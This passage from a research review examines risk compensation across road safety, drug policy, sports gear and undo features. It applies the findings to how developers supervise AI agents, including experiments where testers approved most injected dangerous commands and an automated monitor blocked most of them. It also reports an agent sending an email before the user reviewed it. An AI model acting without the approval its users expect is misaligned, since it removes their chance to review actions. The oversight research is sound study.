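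But that assumes the 45 percent is right, and Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, think such figures are badly inflated. Crash tests leave out drivers' choices, and police reports leave out careful belted drivers who didn't crash. These two methods give estimates of 40 to 60 percent, while studies of whole states give about 10 percent, and Maheshri and Winston attribute the difference to bias. The comparison is less striking than it looks, because a law that persuades only 22 more people in every 100 to wear a belt can't cut deaths by 45 percent. They acknowledge that the studies measure different things, but say this can't explain the gap.

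In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans estimates that the offset for belt laws is between −0.2 and 0.1, with drivers slightly more likely to become careful than careless. The results for people outside cars fit this estimate better than an offset of 0.5.

### Anti-lock brakes

A driver who brakes hard on a wet road can lock the wheels and lose the steering. Anti-lock brakes (ABS) prevent this. On test tracks, they shortened stopping distances and helped drivers steer around obstacles. One analysis of German crash records predicted that fitting ABS to every car would prevent 10 to 15 percent of severe crashes.

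*Improved Safety Through Improved Technical Measures* tested the prediction from Wilde's theory that drivers would cancel the whole safety benefit of ABS by taking more risks. It used a Munich taxi fleet in which some cabs had ABS and others, otherwise identical, did not. The researchers assigned drivers to the two kinds of cab at random. This was important because German insurers had found higher crash rates in cars with ABS, possibly because riskier drivers chose to buy them.

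The two groups had about the same number of crashes over three years. According to Evans, ABS made some types of crash rarer and others more common, and drivers seemed to give up more caution on snow and ice than the brakes justified. Measured by number of crashes, the offset was therefore about 1. But the extra crashes were milder than the ones ABS prevented, so total harm probably fell, which a count of crashes alone would not show.

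This is still the best-designed study of the road cases, but it covered only one fleet in one city, and taxi drivers have more reason to hurry than most people. A single fleet also has few severe crashes, so the study could easily have missed a 10 percent fall in them.

Later crash data from the whole United States show a similar mixture. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, Kahane and Dang's 2009 evaluation for the federal road-safety agency, found that ABS reduced all crashes by about 6 percent in cars and 8 percent in light trucks, but had close to no net effect on fatal crashes. Cars with ABS killed fewer pedestrians but ran off the road more often. The added harm therefore fell mainly on the people in those cars, the reverse of what Peltzman described. *Positive Externalities from Active Car Safety Systems* likewise found in German accident data that ABS and electronic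 stability control reduce the damage in crashes that other drivers cause.

The rise in run-off-road crashes may have happened because ABS lets drivers steer while braking hard, not because of risk compensation. When a driver panics, brakes and swerves, a car without ABS will often skid straight ahead, while a car with ABS will turn and may leave the road. We can't tell from crash totals whether this caused the rise or whether drivers took corners faster because they trusted their brakes.

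### Cars that steer while the driver watches

Partial automation is closer to handing work to an AI agent than seat belts or brakes are, because the car does some of the driving. It keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary.

Reagan and colleagues, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed 20 volunteers in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021). Some drove a Volvo that could steer itself within its lane. After a month, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. They had the same system throughout but watched it less, so this is evidence of falling care rather than rising autonomy.

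In 2024, the IIHS reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for a month. The car warned them when it detected signs that they weren't paying attention. The drivers learned to respond faster, and fewer warnings escalated, but they also spent more time looking away with their hands off the wheel around the time of the warnings. They had learned to do what the system required, which was less than watching the road. Developers who click "approve" the moment a prompt appears may likewise have learned to satisfy the prompt without reviewing the action.

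These studies are small, and Maheshri and Winston object to the method itself because people may drive differently when they know they are being filmed, and those who agree to weeks of filming are probably not typical drivers. Both problems seem more likely to hide inattention than to exaggerate it. It is less clear why attention falls. Drivers may feel protected, or they may just be bored, since watching a machine that rarely fails is boring whether or not it makes them feel safer. Studies of agents have the same problem, because users may stop checking an agent's actions either because they feel protected or because they are tired of approving them.

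It is less clear whether total harm rises. In 2024, the IIHS and its sister organisation, which studies insurance claims, found no convincing evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented crashes beyond those prevented by the cars' other safety features. Maheshri and Winston say there is credible evidence that even low levels of automated safety technology reduce accidents and deaths. But that category is wider than partial automation. It includes features such as automatic emergency braking, which step in briefly after a driver has made a mistake and give drivers no reason to stop watching the road.

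The worst cases come when the car meets something it can't handle. American regulators investigated a series of crashes involving Teslas using Autopilot, including some that hit parked emergency vehicles, and concluded in 2024 that in many of the crashes an attentive driver would have seen the hazard in time. This shows how a system that works nearly all the time can leave people unprepared for the situations it doesn't cover, but it can't be used to calculate an offset because it doesn't measure how many crashes Autopilot prevented.

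### Naloxone

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose if given in time. From about 2010, most American states passed laws that made it easier to obtain. Doleac and Mukherjee argued in a 2018 working paper, *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, that these laws did harm. Because the laws took effect at different times, they could compare places before and after, much as Cohen and Einav had done with seat belts. They found that opioid-related emergency visits and thefts rose, and deaths did not fall. In the Midwest, deaths rose by 14 percent. If naloxone would otherwise have saved lives, these results imply an offset of 1 for the country and more than 1 for the Midwest, along with new harm to theft victims.

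Their paper gives two ways this could happen. People might use opioids more dangerously because an overdose has become less likely to kill them, which would be risk compensation. Or people who would have died might survive and keep using opioids, and so have more chances to overdose or steal, without anyone becoming less careful. Data on visits and thefts by state and year cannot separate the two, and it would be strange to count a survivor's later hospital visit as a failure of naloxone.

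The main reply came from Frank, Humphreys and Pollack in *Does Naloxone Availability Increase Opioid Abuse? The Case For Skepticism* (2018). They pointed out that a naloxone law does not guarantee that people carry naloxone, and that fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, was spreading through some regions, including the Midwest, at about the time the laws passed. Doleac and Mukherjee controlled for a good deal, but a drug supply that becomes deadlier at different times in different states is very hard to control for. Their study also did not measure how much each law increased naloxone use, while the seat belt research was convincing because it measured how much each law increased belt use.

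Other studies of similar laws reached different results. *With a Little Help from My Friends* (Rees and colleagues, 2019) found that naloxone laws reduced opioid deaths by 9 to 11 percent. Abouk, Pacula and Powell (2019) separated the laws by strength and found large reductions in deaths only where pharmacists could supply naloxone on their own authority. Non-fatal emergency visits also rose in those states, as we would expect if more people survived an overdose and reached a hospital. Studies that follow individuals test behaviour more directly. *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?* (Tse and colleagues, 2022) reviewed these studies and found no evidence that people given naloxone used more opioids.

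The claim of a full offset looks weak because the result depends on which laws and years a researcher includes, and the direct evidence on behaviour is against it.

### HIV prophylaxis

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medication that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. The limits of its protection are unusually clear, because it works against HIV but not against syphilis, gonorrhoea or chlamydia. Condoms guard against all four. If people on PrEP stop using condoms, the other three infections should rise even while HIV falls.

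The placebo-controlled trials of PrEP show little sign of risk compensation, and the evidence reviews for the US Preventive Services Task Force found no clear difference in other sexually transmitted infections between people on PrEP and people on placebo. But participants didn't know which pill they had, and someone who thinks the pill may be a placebo has good reason to keep using condoms. These trials are therefore a poor test of risk compensation.

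The PROUD trial in England avoided this problem. McCormack and colleagues (2016) gave PrEP immediately to about half of 544 men who have sex with men, and made the others wait a year. All the men knew which group they were in. Three men in the first group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the second, a reduction of 86 percent that includes the effect of any change in behaviour. Rates of other sexually transmitted infections were similar, although more men in the PrEP group reported condomless sex with many partners.

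Studies of people who chose to take PrEP find a larger change. Traeger and colleagues (2018) reviewed 17 of them, and most showed some increase in condomless sex. The odds of rectal chlamydia were about 59 percent higher, while the increase in infections overall was smaller and could have been due to chance. Some of the increase in recorded infections comes from testing, since people on PrEP have regular check-ups that find infections they would otherwise have missed. In a 2019 Australian study, the same researchers found that infections rose by 41 percent after people started PrEP, but by 12 percent after adjusting for how often they were tested.

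Some PrEP users do take more risks, but this offsets little of the drug's protection against HIV. The harm is mainly in infections that PrEP doesn't prevent, and because most of these are treatable, the benefits far outweigh it. Relaxed supervision of an AI agent would similarly do its harm through mishaps that a checkpoint can't undo, but some of these, such as the deletion of a customer database, might not be fixable by other means.

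### How large the offsets are, and what makes them larger

The estimates range from slightly below 0 to above 1, but the high ones either measure something other than total harm or come from studies with serious problems.

| Measure | Offset within what it protects | Harm outside it |
|---|---|---|
| US car rules of the 1960s | About 1 in Peltzman's study; little or none in re-analyses | More pedestrian deaths in Peltzman's national data; no change according to Robertson |
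| Seat-belt laws | Probably near 0; at most about a half | No clear change in most estimates |
| Anti-lock brakes | About 1 for number of crashes in Munich; smaller for total harm | Fewer pedestrian deaths in US data |
| Partial driving automation | No reliable estimate; attention falls | Crashes in situations the car can't handle; no comparison rate |
| Naloxone laws | 1 or more in Doleac and Mukherjee; well below 1 in later studies | More theft in Doleac and Mukherjee |
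| HIV prophylaxis | Small | Some rise in other infections among people who choose it |

In a review of road studies, Vrolix similarly concluded that changes in behaviour usually reduce the gains from a safety programme without eliminating them.

How much people respond seems to depend most on whether they feel the protection in ordinary use. Evans found no case in which drivers measurably responded to a safety change they couldn't see, and little response to devices that only matter once a crash has happened. Drivers responded more to better grip, braking and acceleration. In an experiment he ran with Herman, drivers waited at a junction and judged the last moment they could cross in front of an oncoming car. More powerful acceleration gave them an extra half second of safety, but they used up 0.37 seconds of it, about 74%, by accepting smaller gaps. Swedish drivers with studded tyres also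 took a bend faster than drivers without them, but still kept a larger margin against skidding.

Drivers in the brake studies could use the extra safety to make quicker trips, which seat belts don't offer. Checkpoints also let people save time, so the brake results are probably a better guide than the belt results to how people will use checkpoints.

The clearest harmful case on Evans's list is the painted crosswalk. A five-year study compared 400 painted American crosswalks with 400 unpainted ones. Drivers hit 177 people in the painted crosswalks and 31 in the unpainted ones. More people used the painted ones, but the rate was still about twice as high after adjusting for that. The study did not randomly assign pedestrians to crosswalks, so some of the difference may come from the kind of people who prefer a marked crossing. Evans's explanation is that the paint made pedestrians feel secure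 while drivers approached no more carefully than before.

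## Experiments on protective equipment and on reversible choices

In an experiment, the researchers decide who gets the protection, so careless people can't choose it for themselves, as they may have with the crosswalks. The researchers can also watch behaviour directly instead of inferring it from deaths. But they can't put volunteers in serious danger, so many experiments use a computer game or an imagined scenario instead.

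### Bicycle helmets in the laboratory

In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) tested whether wearing a helmet makes people take more risks even when it can't protect them. They randomly assigned 80 people to wear either a bicycle helmet (39 people) or a baseball cap (41 people), and told them that a device mounted on it would track their eye movements. The device recorded nothing. Everyone then played 30 rounds of a game in which each press of a button inflated a balloon on a screen and earned pretend money. Players could bank the money at any time, but if the balloon burst first, they lost what they had earned in that round. The balloon burst at a random point between 1 and 128 presses.

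In rounds where the balloon survived, helmet wearers pressed 40.4 times on average and cap wearers 31.1 times. The difference was 0.59 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. Helmet wearers also scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on a questionnaire about seeking thrills and new experiences.

A helmet can't make inflating a balloon on a screen any safer, so the wearers weren't taking more risk in response to added protection. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously reminded them of protection, which made them more willing to take risks of any kind. This would go further than Viscusi's lulling effect, because it could happen even to a developer who knows exactly what a checkpoint covers.

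There are good reasons to doubt the result. Radun and Lajunen, in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, point out that the experimenters knew the purpose of the study, fitted the headgear themselves, and could have unintentionally passed on their expectations. In some psychology experiments, this kind of influence produces effects of one standard deviation. Gamble and Walker also didn't report where they found their participants. If they were students at the same university, some may have known about the laboratory's well-publicised helmet research. Oddly, the helmet also had a larger effect on the questionnaire, which measures a personality trait, than on the game. Radun and Lajunen accept that nobody can tell how much of the result these problems explain.

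The helmet wearers took more risk by pressing more, which would have increased their winnings. Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019) note in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control* that average winnings in this game are highest at 64 presses, so both groups were too cautious. A player who always stopped at 40 would win about 17 percent more than one who always stopped at 31.

Schmidt and colleagues tried to replicate the finding with a different game while recording players' brain activity. On each turn, 40 people, half of them in helmets, chose between a gamble that paid 11 cents or nothing and a safer one with the same average payout, such as 6 cents or 5. The helmet group did not take more risks overall, and its thrill-seeking scores were no higher. However, when the alternative was the safest gamble, people in helmets chose the riskier one 49 percent of the time, compared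 with 26 percent in the other group. This result came from a follow-up comparison and needs to be replicated.

The helmet group also showed less of a brain rhythm that the researchers associate with deliberate control of behaviour. But the strength of the rhythm was unrelated to how many risks a person took, so it doesn't explain the choices. With 20 people per group, the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Gamble and Walker found on the balloon game, so it is only weak evidence against their result.

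A similar claim, that reminders of God encourage people to take risks, supposedly because they feel protected, has held up less well. Nine earlier studies had all supported it. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* describes two attempts to repeat the finding with 1,104 people in total, using methods and analyses registered in advance, and both failed. Helmets might still increase risk-taking even if religious reminders don't, but the proposed mechanism is much the same. There is therefore little evidence at present that protection makes people bolder about risks in general.

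### Helmets on real rides

*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 23 studies of whether wearing a helmet is associated with riskier behaviour. Eighteen did not support the idea, three were mixed, and two supported it. Both supportive studies came from the same British laboratory. One was the balloon experiment. In the other, Walker rode a bicycle himself and found that drivers passed closer to him when he wore a helmet, though a later re-analysis of his data found no difference among the closest passes. Neither supportive study measured whether cyclists ride differently when they wear a helmet.

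The count makes the case against risk compensation look stronger than it is, though. Sixteen of the studies used surveys or crash records, mostly to compare people who wear helmets with people who don't. Ten studies in the review found that wearers behaved more safely, for example by being less likely to drink before riding. But careful people may be more likely to wear helmets, and a careful person could still ride a little faster with one on. Only three studies measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet.

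All three experiments were Norwegian. In the first, 35 cyclists rode down a 400-metre hill. Those who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without one, while the others rode at the same speed with or without one. A second experiment with 27 cyclists found the same pattern. This is one of the few results here that researchers have repeated, although the same group ran both experiments.

Esmaeilikia and colleagues count these studies as evidence against risk compensation, because slowing down without a helmet doesn't prove that people sped up when they first put one on. That is correct, but the habitual wearers' speed still depended on whether they were wearing a helmet. They may have gradually settled on a speed that felt comfortable with one, or they may have felt uneasy without something they were used to.

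Fyhri, Sundfør and colleagues (2018) looked for the start of such a habit. They had 31 people who didn't routinely wear helmets ride 2.4 kilometres downhill with and without one, had them wear helmets on another route during a break of up to two hours, and then repeated the test. After the break, the average difference in speed between riding with and without a helmet was 0.32 km/h, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.5. This makes a large short-term effect unlikely. But two hours is very little time to form a habit, and a developer may use checkpoints every day for a year. An experiment that gives new users an undo button for an afternoon could miss a change that would show up if experienced users lost the button.

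People most often cite a Bordeaux study for the opposite conclusion, and Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018) explain what went wrong with it in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*. The French researchers lent bicycles to 1,798 people and randomly offered some of them a free helmet, a brochure about helmets, or both. Cameras around the city recorded 587 of the cyclists. Men in helmets averaged 19.2 km/h and men without them 16.8 km/h, and the French team attributed the difference to risk compensation.

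But the study compared men who chose to wear a helmet with men who didn't, and nobody had measured their speeds beforehand. A man might ride slowly to work without a helmet and wear one for a fast ride at the weekend. Schleinitz and colleagues favour this explanation for their own study of everyday cycling in Germany, where the link between helmets and speed disappeared after they adjusted for trip length. Comparing the French researchers' randomly assigned groups would have avoided the problem, but cyclists wore helmets in fewer than 4 percent of the sightings, so the groups probably differed too little in helmet use to detect any effect.

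Of 20 publications that cited the Bordeaux study, 15 used it as evidence of risk compensation. Radun and Lajunen admit making the same mistake in an earlier report. Researchers could just as easily make it when studying coding agents, since a developer may save a commit because she is about to let the agent try something risky.

Any compensation by cyclists also seems too small to affect injuries much. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* reports that Olivier and Creighton's estimate of the benefit of helmets barely changed when they adjusted it for possible risk compensation.

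### Avalanche airbags

An avalanche airbag resembles a checkpoint more than a helmet does, because it deals well with one kind of harm and poorly with others that happen at the same time. It is a backpack with one or two balloons that a skier inflates when an avalanche catches her. Larger objects tend to rise to the top of moving snow, so the balloons make a deep burial less likely. They are not designed to protect her from falls, hitting rocks or trees, or being buried in a gully where the snow piles up.

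Haegeli and colleagues analyzed past accidents and found that an inflated airbag cut the death rate among people caught in avalanches from 22 percent to 11 percent. In about a fifth of cases the airbag doesn't inflate, because the skier fails to trigger it or the equipment breaks. Counting those cases raises the death rate with an airbag to 14 percent. Skiers with airbags would therefore have to get caught nearly 1.6 times as often before their risk of dying returned to its old level.

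Most of the research relies on what skiers say they would do. Haegeli, Rupf and Karlen (2019) surveyed 163 airbag owners and 243 non-owners for *Do avalanche airbags lead to riskier choices among backcountry and out-of-bounds skiers?* Participants repeatedly chose between two ski runs under a given level of avalanche danger, with and without an airbag. Non-owners seemed to choose more aggressive terrain when they imagined having an airbag, but owners' choices didn't change when they imagined skiing without theirs.

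An earlier survey by Eyland and Thibeault had a similar result. Of 343 people, 80 said they would accept more danger if they had an airbag and a device that helps buried skiers breathe. On average, those 80 raised their limit from 4.8 to 5.9 on a ten-point scale. Of the 80, 51 had never carried an airbag.

Both surveys suggest that people without the equipment expect it to make them bolder. In the Norwegian helmet experiments, by contrast, only habitual wearers changed their speed. Owners may have already become bolder and could no longer imagine skiing differently. Non-owners may also have been wrong about how they would behave, which is the usual concern with stated intentions.

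Researchers have described the results of another survey differently. In *Avalanche Airbags and Risk Compensation*, Wolken, Zweifel and Tschiesner (2014) asked 387 people to judge 19 slopes. They report no evidence of risk compensation and say that thrill-seeking best predicted whether someone would ski a slope. According to Haegeli and colleagues, however, airbag users in that survey saw the same risk as everyone else but were more willing to ski. The users may have been bolder to begin with, but that can't explain why 18 percent of them said they had at least once skied a slope they would have avoided without an airbag. If they remembered correctly, the airbag changed a real decision for at least this minority.

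Haegeli and colleagues also asked people whether they had ever been caught in an avalanche, and asked airbag owners whether this happened before or after they bought the airbag. Skiers who were more thrill-seeking had a higher rate of such incidents with airbags than without. The researchers consider this their most direct evidence, and it does concern real events. But they calculated the rates from years of experience, not days on the mountain, so someone who bought an airbag because she had started skiing twice as often would appear to have become more reckless. Despite their finding, the researchers don't think the possibility of risk compensation is a strong argument against airbags.

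The best evidence on actual behaviour comes from *The German Alpine Club (DAV) Ski Touring Study* (Streicher, Brugger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 157 groups, 465 people in all, in the car parks of three ski areas in the Austrian Alps, before the groups set out and after they returned. Experts had identified that day's dangerous spots, so the researchers could rate both the route each group planned and the one it took. Groups with more avalanche airbags did not choose riskier routes or pass more dangerous spots.

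The researchers didn't assign the airbags, so other differences between the groups could still hide a small effect. They also spoke only to people who had decided to go out. Airbags were slightly more common on days with a higher avalanche warning (a correlation of 0.18). Cautious skiers may pack an airbag because of the warning, but having an airbag may also persuade some people to go out when they would otherwise have stayed home. Comparing routes can't detect the second effect. Similarly, a study of how carefully developers supervise an agent on a given task would miss the tasks they handed over only because they had checkpoints.

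Streicher and colleagues also asked people how much an airbag protects them. On average, groups guessed that 42 of every 100 people caught in an avalanche die without an airbag and 24 die with one. The true figures are 22 and 14, so people thought airbags save about twice as many lives as they do. They exaggerated the danger much more than the protection, since their guesses imply that an airbag cuts the risk of dying by 42 percent, which is close to the true 36 percent.

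The skiers were vaguer about what an airbag doesn't protect against. When the researchers asked about its limits, 36 percent of groups mentioned injuries from impact and 28 percent mentioned terrain where the snow buries people deeply. Some of the others may have known about these limits without mentioning them. Still, these were experienced skiers using a simple device, and a developer has to remember many more things that a rewind doesn't undo.

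### Choices people can take back

Helmets and airbags reduce the damage when something goes wrong, whereas an undo button lets people reverse their choice. Psychologists have studied reversible choices separately.

Gilbert and Ebert (2002) had photography students at Harvard make two prints and keep one. Some students could swap their print over the next few days, while others had to make a final choice. The students who could swap liked their print less. Other students didn't foresee this, and when given the choice, most people preferred to keep their options open. Gilbert and Ebert suggest that people make the best of an outcome once they are stuck with it, but keep judging it while they can still change it.

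This suggests one way reversibility could make people more careful. A developer who can still discard an agent's changes might keep looking for faults in them, whereas one who has already published them has a reason to convince herself that they are fine. Bullens and colleagues (2014) found some support for this in five experiments. Reversible decisions tended to make people more vigilant and more focused on avoiding mistakes than final decisions did.

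Neither set of experiments measured whether people checked their work before committing to it, the kind of care that matters most when sending an email or changing a live database. The options they studied were also all harmless. The students knew both prints were acceptable and only had to decide which they liked better.

Shopping gives better evidence on whether people act more freely when they can reverse a decision, because a lenient returns policy works like an undo button and researchers can count purchases and returns. Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling (2016) combined the results of 21 papers on returns policies. More lenient policies increased purchases more than they increased returns. This resembles a rise in autonomy, since people did more of something when they could back out of it. Customers kept most of the extra purchases, so the increase doesn't show that they chose badly. Longer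 return periods were associated with fewer returns, perhaps because customers didn't have to hurry and then forgot to return the product or grew attached to it.

### Undo and planning at the computer

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who helped set the principles of modern interface design in the 1980s, advised designers to make actions easy to reverse so that users would feel less anxious and explore unfamiliar options. He was giving design advice, not reporting an experiment, but he predicted the same effect as Peltzman and treated the extra risk-taking as a benefit.

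O'Hara and Payne (1998, 1999) had people solve computer puzzles, such as sliding numbered tiles into order, and varied how much effort or waiting each move required. People relied on trial and error when moves were quick and easy, but thought further ahead and needed fewer moves when each one took more effort or time. O'Hara and Payne also varied how hard it was to recover from an error, and people planned more when it was harder.

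This is the closest older research comes to an experiment on checkpoints. The experimenters measured what people did rather than what they intended, and controlled how hard it was to recover. The effect appeared in more than one experiment. The results support the claim that easy recovery reduces care on each task, at least if care means thinking before acting.

Planning less may be sensible when mistakes are easy to undo, but it can also mean learning less. Trudel and Payne (1995) had people learn to use a simulated digital watch by pressing its buttons, and those with a limit on the number of presses learned more than those who could press freely. A developer who lets an agent try one fix after another, rewinding each time, may likewise get working code without finding out why the earlier attempts failed. She would then be less able to recognise a dangerous command later.

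People could reverse every move in these puzzles. The experiments therefore show that people plan less when every mistake is easy to undo, but they didn't test whether people would notice a rare move that couldn't be undone.

### Security software and backups

In information security, risk compensation might mean that someone with antivirus software opens more suspicious attachments, or that someone with a backup worries less about losing files. Renaud and Warkentin (2017), in a paper on risk homeostasis, argue that such behavior could cancel some of the benefit of security measures, but that it is very hard to confirm that it happens.

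Researchers can't ethically infect people's computers to find out how careless they have become, and people asked about their habits report only what they are willing to admit. Unlike a road crash, a stolen password may go unnoticed, so neither the victim nor the researcher can tell how much risk she was taking. Researchers who study only how people handle attachments would also miss it if someone who got better antivirus software took more risk elsewhere, for example by reusing an old password.

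Many people also use computers that belong to an employer. Click records can't show whether they take more risks because they trust the software to catch a virus (risk compensation) or because they expect the IT department to deal with the consequences (moral hazard).

Researchers can still observe risky acts without causing harm. Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011) offered to pay people on a website for small jobs to download and run an unknown program, which was in fact harmless. Of those who viewed the job, 22 percent ran the program when the payment was one cent, and 43 percent when it was one dollar. This is much better evidence of whether people run unknown programs than a questionnaire would be. The results show that people will trade security for small rewards. But the researchers varied the payment and not the protection, so the results don't show whether antivirus software or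 a backup leads people to trade away more security.

An experiment could give all participants the same job and give a random half of them a backup first. But the researchers would have to tell that half about the backup, and this might remind them of the danger and make them more careful, as fastening a seat belt might.

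## Experiments with people who use AI agents

AI agents are easier to experiment on than security software. A researcher can script an agent to ask for permission to delete a database and then record the user's answer without deleting anything. The experiments so far mostly measure either autonomy, meaning how much people want an agent to do alone, or care, meaning how well they check its requests.

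### Five tasks with OpenClaw

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports a study in which 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All of them had used chatbots, but none had used an agent with such a wide range of actions. They worked through five everyday tasks with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven questions. The table gives the average ratings for four of those questions.

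| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first | Wanted to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

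Trust was lowest for the email, at 3.10, and the wish for approval was by far the highest, at 4.65. The email's approval rating differed statistically significantly from that of every other task, and its trust rating from that of every task except the schedule. OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it first, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been most confusing or risky. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it.

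The size of the possible loss doesn't explain the pattern. Pochampally and colleagues designed the submission check as the highest-stakes task, since a mistake could mean handing in the wrong version of graded work. Yet students wanted the agent to ask first less often on this task than on any other. The agent only named a file, which the student could look at before submitting anything, whereas an email to a professor can't be taken back. This suggests that people give an agent more autonomy when they can still reverse or reject what it does, as risk compensation would require.

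But the study can't show that reversibility made the difference. The email was also the only output that reached another person, and a student might want to approve a message to a professor even if she could recall it an hour later. Two other tasks would help to separate these explanations. One is sending an email that waits in an outbox for ten minutes, so that it will reach someone else but can be cancelled before then. The other is permanently deleting a private file, which can't be undone but which no one else would see. The study included neither, and it compared different tasks rather than the same task with and without an undo button.

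The lost trust could also have other explanations. Students rated the email lowest for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect a worse email. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, so it was also the first time they saw the agent do more than look up an answer. And eight of the 20 were surprised when the agent saved a schedule to their folder without telling them. People seem to dislike actions they didn't expect, even ones as easy to undo as saving a file.

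The students also didn't decide how much autonomy to give the agent; only after it had acted did they rate what they would have wanted. Neither their wish to check the result nor the amount of supervision they thought the agent needed differed significantly between tasks. The study therefore offers some evidence about autonomy, from a small and unusual group, and almost none about how careful people are.

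### What developers say they would allow

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 82.2 percent said they were more likely to grant an agent permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Three interviewees said they paid less attention to requests in such an environment because they relied on the sandbox. One survey respondent wanted agents confined to selected folders and tools so that they wouldn't have to pay attention all the time.

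These people describe risk compensation: when they use a sandbox, they give agents more autonomy and take less care. They don't seem to regard this as a mistake, and it may not be one if the sandbox contains the harm. The effect of recovery features was less clear. One interviewee used Git and backups to make mistakes recoverable, but still preferred to delete files personally when an agent asked to do it.

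Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. More than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. That category combines sandboxes, activity logs and undo, so we can't tell how many developers would delegate more because of undo alone. Autonomy also varied much more between developers than between development activities, which fits poorly with the Virginia Tech study. Perhaps most programming activities are about equally easy to reverse, or perhaps a developer's habits matter more than the task.

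Wu and colleagues also found that 61 percent of developers who closely reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without a close look. This is a bad way to divide attention, because checkpoints and Git are best at restoring code, while a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than others. This may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts, but knowing about the danger evidently isn't enough to make people check.

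Users of AI tools in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also said they checked less when a task was unimportant or they were in a hurry. They would presumably check less too if a checkpoint made a task feel less important to get right. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) lists reversibility, price and urgency among the factors that decide when a shopping agent should buy without asking. All of this is self-reported, though, and the avalanche surveys showed that people who don't own a safety device may be poor judges of how they would behave with one.

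### One dangerous command among many prompts

If a safety net leads people to stop reviewing an agent's actions, the harm depends on how effective their reviewing was. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on this. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the experiment. The testers knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

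Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the dangerous command. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Testers who met the command early in a session stopped it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed about the same throughout the session.

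These results suggest that people already take so little care at the prompt that they could not take much less. The testers let through about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands. If they had switched off the prompts, all 100 would have run, which is 16 percent more. So a checkpoint that reduced the average damage from such commands by more than 14 percent would leave a similar user better off even if she stopped reading prompts entirely, as long as she gave the agent the same amount of work. After 50 prompts, a reduction of just over 5 percent would be enough.

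The worked example in the theory section assumed that supervised tasks always go right. If supervision means answering prompts, that assumption is much too optimistic, and moving a task from supervised to unsupervised adds less risk than the example implied. An increase in the number of tasks a developer hands over could then matter more than the loss of review. But the experiment didn't measure other kinds of care, such as watching the agent work, reading its changes afterwards, or deciding not to give it access to a live database.

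The testers also added little protection beyond the automated check. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers mostly caught commands that auto mode would have caught anyway, so a developer who relaxes because auto mode is on loses very little of this kind of protection.

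However, the testers may have relaxed because the code wasn't theirs. They would have lost nothing if a command had wiped the project, and a tester who assumed that the environment was disposable had no reason to refuse such a command. Real developers might be much more careful with their own work, so safeguards could reduce their caution by more. If the testers did relax because they felt that nothing was at stake, and so stopped checking, the experiment would itself be a sign of risk compensation. We can't tell without a second group working on their own projects. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful than usual.

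The fact that testers didn't own the code doesn't easily explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent, since they didn't own it at the start of the session either. Approval fatigue explains it better. The testers' protection hadn't changed, so people can become much less careful without feeling safer. A developer who stops reading prompts a month after getting checkpoints might therefore have stopped anyway. The fall itself is somewhat uncertain, though, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomised when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

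Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. To judge the 89 percent, we would need to know how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. Not knowing this weakens the claim that auto mode is better than people, but not the finding that people do badly. The same report gives some support for that finding, because users approve 97 percent of prompts in ordinary use, though most of those prompts are probably harmless. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

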